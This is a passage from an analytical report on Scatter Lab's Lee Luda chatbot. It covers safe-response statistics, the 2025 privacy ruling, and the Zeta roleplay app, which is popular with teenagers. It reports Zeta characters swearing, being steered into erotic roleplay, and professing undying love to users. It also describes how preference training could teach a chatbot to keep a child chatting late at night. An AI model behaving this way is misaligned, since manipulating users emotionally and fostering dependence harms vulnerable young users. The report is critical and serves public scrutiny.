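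The definition of "safe" and the identity of the judges are also missing. A reply that contains no insult but agrees with a user's insult might pass under one definition and fail under another. The sample may also have included the prepared replies and thousands of variations on "good night" and "haha", nearly all of which would pass.

Even taken at face value, the figure means that a regular user could expect to see an unsafe reply sooner or later. If every reply has the same 0.44% chance of being unsafe, independently of the others, the chance of at least one unsafe reply in *n* replies is:

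1 − 0.9956^*n*

This puts the chance of at least one unsafe reply at about 36% over 100 replies and 73% over 300. Some enthusiastic users passed 300 replies on their first day. At the company's target of 99% safe replies, the chances would be 63% and 95%. Oh cites 80 million conversations with version 1.0 within days of its launch. If these were single messages and the chatbot wrote half of them, a rate of 0.44% would mean 176,000 unsafe replies.

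Unsafe replies cluster in the conversations of people who provoke them. Suppose 1,000 users receive 100 replies each, and 440 of the 100,000 replies are unsafe, for an average safe rate of 99.56%. If 20 of these users persistently try to provoke the chatbot and succeed one time in five, they would receive 400 of the unsafe replies, leaving 40 for the other 980 people. An ordinary user would then have about a 4% chance of seeing an unsafe reply, compared with 36% if the same 440 replies were spread at random.

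That is fairly good news for most users, but some people raise subjects the chatbot handles badly without trying to provoke it. A lesbian user might mention her girlfriend every day. Suppose that one reply in 1,000 concerns sexual minorities and that half of those replies are hateful. They would lower the overall safe-response rate by only 0.05 percentage points, so the chatbot could respond hatefully half the time this user mentioned her girlfriend and still comfortably beat its target. To find such a failure, Scatter Lab would have to sample replies on each sensitive subject separately and publish a rate for each.

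## What outside scrutiny found after the relaunch

Scatter Lab measured the 99.56% safe-response rate itself. The clearest outside findings since the relaunch concern related matters rather than Lee Luda 2.0. In 2025 a court ruled on the private messages used to build Lee Luda 1.0, and journalists tried Zeta, a newer Scatter Lab app.

### The return of a popular chatbot

By late 2023 the company's reputation had largely recovered, at least in the business press. Asia Economy reported that it had two million users, apparently counting both Lee Luda and a second chatbot, Kang Da-on. Lee Luda's users talked to it for an average of 16 minutes a day. The article is friendly and includes a sample conversation that Scatter Lab provided, and the reporter does not describe trying to provoke a bad reply. It is decent evidence that people liked the chatbot, but not enough to confirm the safe-response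 rate.

Kang Da-on's persona is an attentive, comforting 25-year-old male art student. A studio that makes virtual humans created the character's face, and Scatter Lab posted about its daily life on Instagram. Offering a young man as well as a young woman partly answers the complaint that the company had made affection a woman's job, but it doesn't change how Lee Luda talks. Oh was still criticising Lee Luda's persona in 2025.

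The original privacy violation also continued to attract criticism. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Intimacies*, Parke (2025) discusses it alongside the wider problem of AI personas that simulate human intimacy. The two are connected because people tell a friend things they would not type into a search engine. A more convincing companion therefore collects more sensitive information, even if the company obtained all its training data properly.

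It is unclear whether the PIPC ever examined version 2.0. The commission's 2021 decision predates Luda Gen 1, so it cannot count as approval of the new system. Moon (2025), in *This is the AI chatbot captivating 1 million Korean teens*, reports that regulators ordered "a full audit" along with the fine, but does not say who carried it out, what it found or whether it covered version 2.0. Asia Economy's profile does not mention a PIPC review either.

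### The lawsuit over the old messages

People whose messages Scatter Lab had used began organising a lawsuit within days of the first chatbot's suspension. On 22 January 2021, Kang reported in *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' Personal Information Leak Class Action Lawsuit Officially Begins* that about 300 would take part at first. By the previous evening, 286 had signed up on a website for joint lawsuits. Their law firm, Taerim, planned to wait for the government's findings before claiming damages.

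Scatter Lab had promised to destroy the response database after the PIPC's investigation, and the plaintiffs feared that without it they could not prove what it had contained. They asked the court to preserve both the database and the 10 billion messages from which the company had selected it. Kang does not give the outcome. The chief executive said in August 2021 that Scatter Lab had erased its databases, so if the court agreed to the request, somebody must have kept a copy.

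The Seoul Eastern District Court ruled on 12 June 2025, almost four and a half years after the plaintiffs organised. The court found, as the PIPC had, that Scatter Lab had used the messages without clear, meaningful consent, according to *Class Action Plaintiffs v. Scatter Lab*, a case summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells.

Scatter Lab also argued that it needed no consent because it had pseudonymised the data sufficiently and training the chatbot was "scientific research". Article 28-2 of PIPA lets a company use pseudonymised information without consent for statistics, scientific research and archiving in the public interest. The law's definition of research includes privately funded work and the development of technology, so the research claim was not absurd. But the company had to win on both points, and the court rejected both.

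The ruling on research could matter more for Lee Luda 2.0. If poor pseudonymisation had been the only problem, a company could pseudonymise private chats properly and then train on them without asking anyone. But if training a commercial chatbot is not scientific research, this exemption doesn't apply, however well the chats are pseudonymised. Scatter Lab would then have to rely on the renewed consent, which did not cover the other person in each chat. However, the case concerned the old data, and a higher court may read the exemption differently.

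Civil society groups had already criticised the law behind this defence in a 2021 submission to the Human Rights Commission. The Asia Business Daily reported their complaint that a package of amendments known as the "Data 3 Laws" had broadly allowed companies to use personal information commercially without consent. Those amendments introduced the pseudonymisation rules that Scatter Lab later cited in court.

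The court awarded each affected user between 100,000 won ($73) and 400,000 won (Lee, 2025, *South Korean AI developer appeals court-ordered payouts in data-breach lawsuit*). A South Korean privacy suit of this kind generally pays only the people who join it, although English-language accounts call this one a class action. If 300 plaintiffs had each received the maximum, Scatter Lab would have owed 120 million won, a little more than the PIPC's penalty. Paying the same range of awards to all 600,000 people whose messages it had used would have cost between 60 billion and 240 billion won.

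Scatter Lab had appealed by mid-July 2025, and Hogan Lovells lists the judgment as effective but under appeal.

### Conversations as a business asset

The plaintiffs treated the messages as something the company had taken from them. Jieun Lee's 2025 article in *New Media & Society* is about what the company turned such messages into. It covers "artificial sociality", or technology that gives the appearance of social behaviour, and the "assetization" of data, which means turning data into something a company controls and expects to profit from. According to a summary by the European Communication Research and Education Association (ECREA), Lee analyses how Scatter Lab used people's language to develop Lee Luda and shows that a company can put even harmful or abusive data to commercial use.

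Scatter Lab's business after the relaunch fits this argument well. Shin reports in *SK Telecom invests in chatbot start-up Scatter Lab* that the telecom company bought a stake for 15 billion won ($11.2 million) in April 2023. That is more than twice the 6.4 billion won that Oh says the company had raised earlier, and about 145 times the PIPC's penalty. The two companies planned to develop a large language model together and add an empathetic conversation service to SK Telecom's digital assistant, A. (pronounced "A dot").

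In September 2023 Scatter Lab opened PingPong Studio, a platform where other businesses could build characters. Asia Economy reports that making a character like Lee Luda took two to three months. The platform used PingPong-1, a small language model that is cheaper to adapt than a large one. SK Telecom was the first customer, and its characters included a fearless job seeker called Gil Bitna. The chief executive also hoped to sell to companies in gaming, entertainment, commerce, education and mental health care.

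PingPong Studio also offered technology to stop a client's chatbot from using abusive language or hate speech. This may be an example of what Jieun Lee means by the commercial use of abusive data. An abuse classifier needs examples of abuse, and users had sent Lee Luda 1.0 many. If Scatter Lab trained its classifier on those messages, it was selling a product built partly from the abuse that helped bring down its first chatbot. This is a guess, because Asia Economy does not report which data the company used.

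Even if the guess is right, it is not obviously a scandal. A company that deleted every abusive message would find it harder to recognise new ones, and later users would suffer. SK Telecom may also have been paying mainly for expertise. Its announcement praised Scatter Lab's ability in affective computing (software that deals with emotion) and did not mention a store of messages.

But expertise of this kind is hard to separate from data. The title of Jieun Lee's article quotes a phrase about capacities for social interaction "just being absorbed by the model". A company can delete the original conversations and still own a model trained on them to imitate how friends talk. Scatter Lab was therefore right to promise to destroy the first chatbot's model as well, if the aim was to give up what it had gained from the messages, though it could hardly destroy what its engineers had learned.

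Scatter Lab sees the same conversations as a service to people who need companionship. Its chief executive told 채 in August 2021 that for some users Lee Luda had been "the only friend that loved them". By 2023 the company was presenting attachment as a selling point. Asia Economy describes users forming attachments to AI with a distinct personality, and calls this a necessary role in industries that require emotional communication.

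A chatbot could plausibly help lonely people. It answers at three in the morning, can discuss the same breakup repeatedly, and may comfort someone who would otherwise talk to nobody. But to show that it helps, the company would need to follow lonely users for some months and compare them with similar people who did not use it, because minutes of use don't show whether they benefited.

People who become attached to a chatbot also come to depend on the company's decisions. In January 2021, users who thought of Lee Luda as their only friend suddenly lost access to it because Scatter Lab had mishandled other people's data.

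### Zeta and its teenage users

In April 2024 Scatter Lab launched Zeta, an app on which users create characters and act out stories with them. To distinguish it from Lee Luda, the company told Moon, "We built a story engine." Its product lead, Jung Ji-su, said the team had expected people to enjoy a slightly wider choice of characters, but that users wanted to be the protagonist. The app grew to about a million characters.

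Zeta runs on Spotwrite-1, another of Scatter Lab's own small models. Zeta often offers users two replies and asks them to pick one, and the company feeds their choices back into the model. Jung calls this a "data flywheel", in which better replies increase use and so produce more choices to learn from. Users' engagement with Zeta clearly produces data that the company owns.

Moon does not describe the training method. A common one gives every reply a score and assumes that the chance of a user preferring reply *a* to reply *b* depends on the difference between their scores:

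*P(a over b)* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*score of a* − *score of b*))

Two replies with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen. A reply that scores one point higher than the other has a 73% chance. Training first fits the scores to users' past choices, then adjusts the chatbot to write replies that score highly.

Suppose a girl tells a character at one in the morning that she has school tomorrow, and she can choose between a reply that wishes her good night and one that begs her to stay five more minutes. If most users in her position pick the second, the model will learn to beg, even though nobody at Scatter Lab wanted to keep children awake. Jung told Moon that "accuracy is not the point" and that the aim was for replies to feel emotionally engaging.

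People use Zeta a lot, but published estimates of how much differ widely. The app tracker Mobile Index reported an average of 2 hours and 46 minutes a day in June 2025, more than for YouTube, TikTok or Instagram. Another tracker, WiseApp Retail, reported 17.3 hours per user for the whole month, or about 35 minutes a day. Both could be right if Mobile Index counted only the days when a person opened the app, since about six such days would add up to 17 hours. Even 35 minutes a day is twice the figure for Lee Luda in 2023.

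The number of users is also uncertain. WiseApp counted 3.04 million in June, while Scatter Lab reported about 900,000 monthly active users in August. The company said that 87% were in their teens or twenties and 65% were female, but would not disclose the share of teenagers. Moon reports an estimate that most are under 20. If that is right, even the company's lower count implies at least 450,000 users under 20, equal to about one in eight South Koreans aged 12 to 19.

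Two newspapers tested the app in 2025. The Asia Business Daily's *Mainly Used by Teens and Young Adults* describes the conversation as so absorbing that the reporter wanted to keep chatting instead of working. But characters swore freely, and one called "Stalker An Sumin" installed a hidden camera in a men's locker room. The reporter found that another, "Runaway Girl Support", could be set to follow the user home.

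When the reporter typed profanity to a character on Naver Webtoon, a rival service, the character reprimanded the reporter. The comparison is inexact because the complaint about Zeta was that its characters swore, but it does show that another Korean company had chosen to be stricter.

The Korea Herald took out a subscription and tested Ha-rin, a character who is a shy transfer student. The testers easily steered her into erotic exchanges, although these never became explicit pornography. Another character, Su-hyeon, is a school bully who humiliates the user with strong profanity. Users had interacted with Kwon Seo-hyuk, a tragic romantic lead, more than 56.3 million times by February 2025. When one user reminded this character that it was an AI, it replied that it would keep loving them even after a reset.

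These tests show how hard it is to carry Lee Luda 2.0's safeguards over to a new product, but not how Lee Luda 2.0 itself behaves, since Zeta has a different model and user-written characters. A filter that blocked every insult on Zeta would block Su-hyeon, whose insults attract users. A classifier cannot decide which insults belong in a story or which stories are fit for a 15-year-old, so the company has to.

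Scatter Lab's in-house lawyer, Ha Joo-young, told Moon that the company had built new anonymisation processes and brought in external experts after the first scandal because it "could not afford another mistake". She did not claim the filters were perfect, and pointed to 2.3 billion conversations a month (presumably messages). At that volume, one failure in 100,000 would mean 23,000 failures a month. The chief executive gave The Asia Business Daily a vaguer reply, promising to follow ethical principles and use "various safeguards".

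Unlike the first Lee Luda, which had no age limit, Zeta bans users under 14. Ha said its content thresholds were similar to those for a film rated 15 and over, but Apple's and Google's app stores both rated it suitable from age 12. Neither newspaper describes how Scatter Lab checks users' ages, and no outside body reviews the content as one would for a film.

Lee Chang-ho, a senior researcher at the National Youth Policy Institute, thinks the comparison with films is wrong because teenagers watch a violent or erotic scene in a film but help write and act out the scene on Zeta. This is a reasonable objection to borrowing the thresholds unchanged, although taking part also lets users change the direction of the scene, which film viewers can't do.

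He also worries about attachment, and told Moon that teenagers cannot tell where the algorithm ends and their own feelings begin. This is his professional judgement, not a measured result. His team surveyed nearly 6,000 students in early 2024 and found most used generative AI for about half an hour a day, mainly for homework, but Zeta had barely launched by then, if at all. The more worrying evidence comes from the company. Jung said some users had spent over 1,000 hours with a single character in eight months, an average of more than four hours a day.

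### The rules a relaunch would meet now

A company planning such a relaunch today would face more regulation than Scatter Lab did in 2022. In December 2025 the law firm Daeryun reported that a National Assembly committee had approved a PIPA amendment raising the maximum fine for serious data leaks from 3% to 10% of revenue. The PIPC also published guidance in August 2025 on handling personal information in generative AI. Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2025* (2025) notes that earlier debate about AI in South Korea had centred on a few questions, including whether companies may process publicly available personal information. The AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, goes further and requires companies to tell users in advance that a service uses generative AI. This would have changed little for Lee Luda, which Scatter Lab always presented as an AI friend, and would do little about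 users' attachment. Lee Sun-goo, who teaches science and technology policy at Yonsei University, told Moon in 2025 that existing privacy law had been enough to punish the misuse of data in the first Lee Luda. She did not think fixed rules alone could deal with teenagers' overuse of Zeta or its sexualised roleplay.
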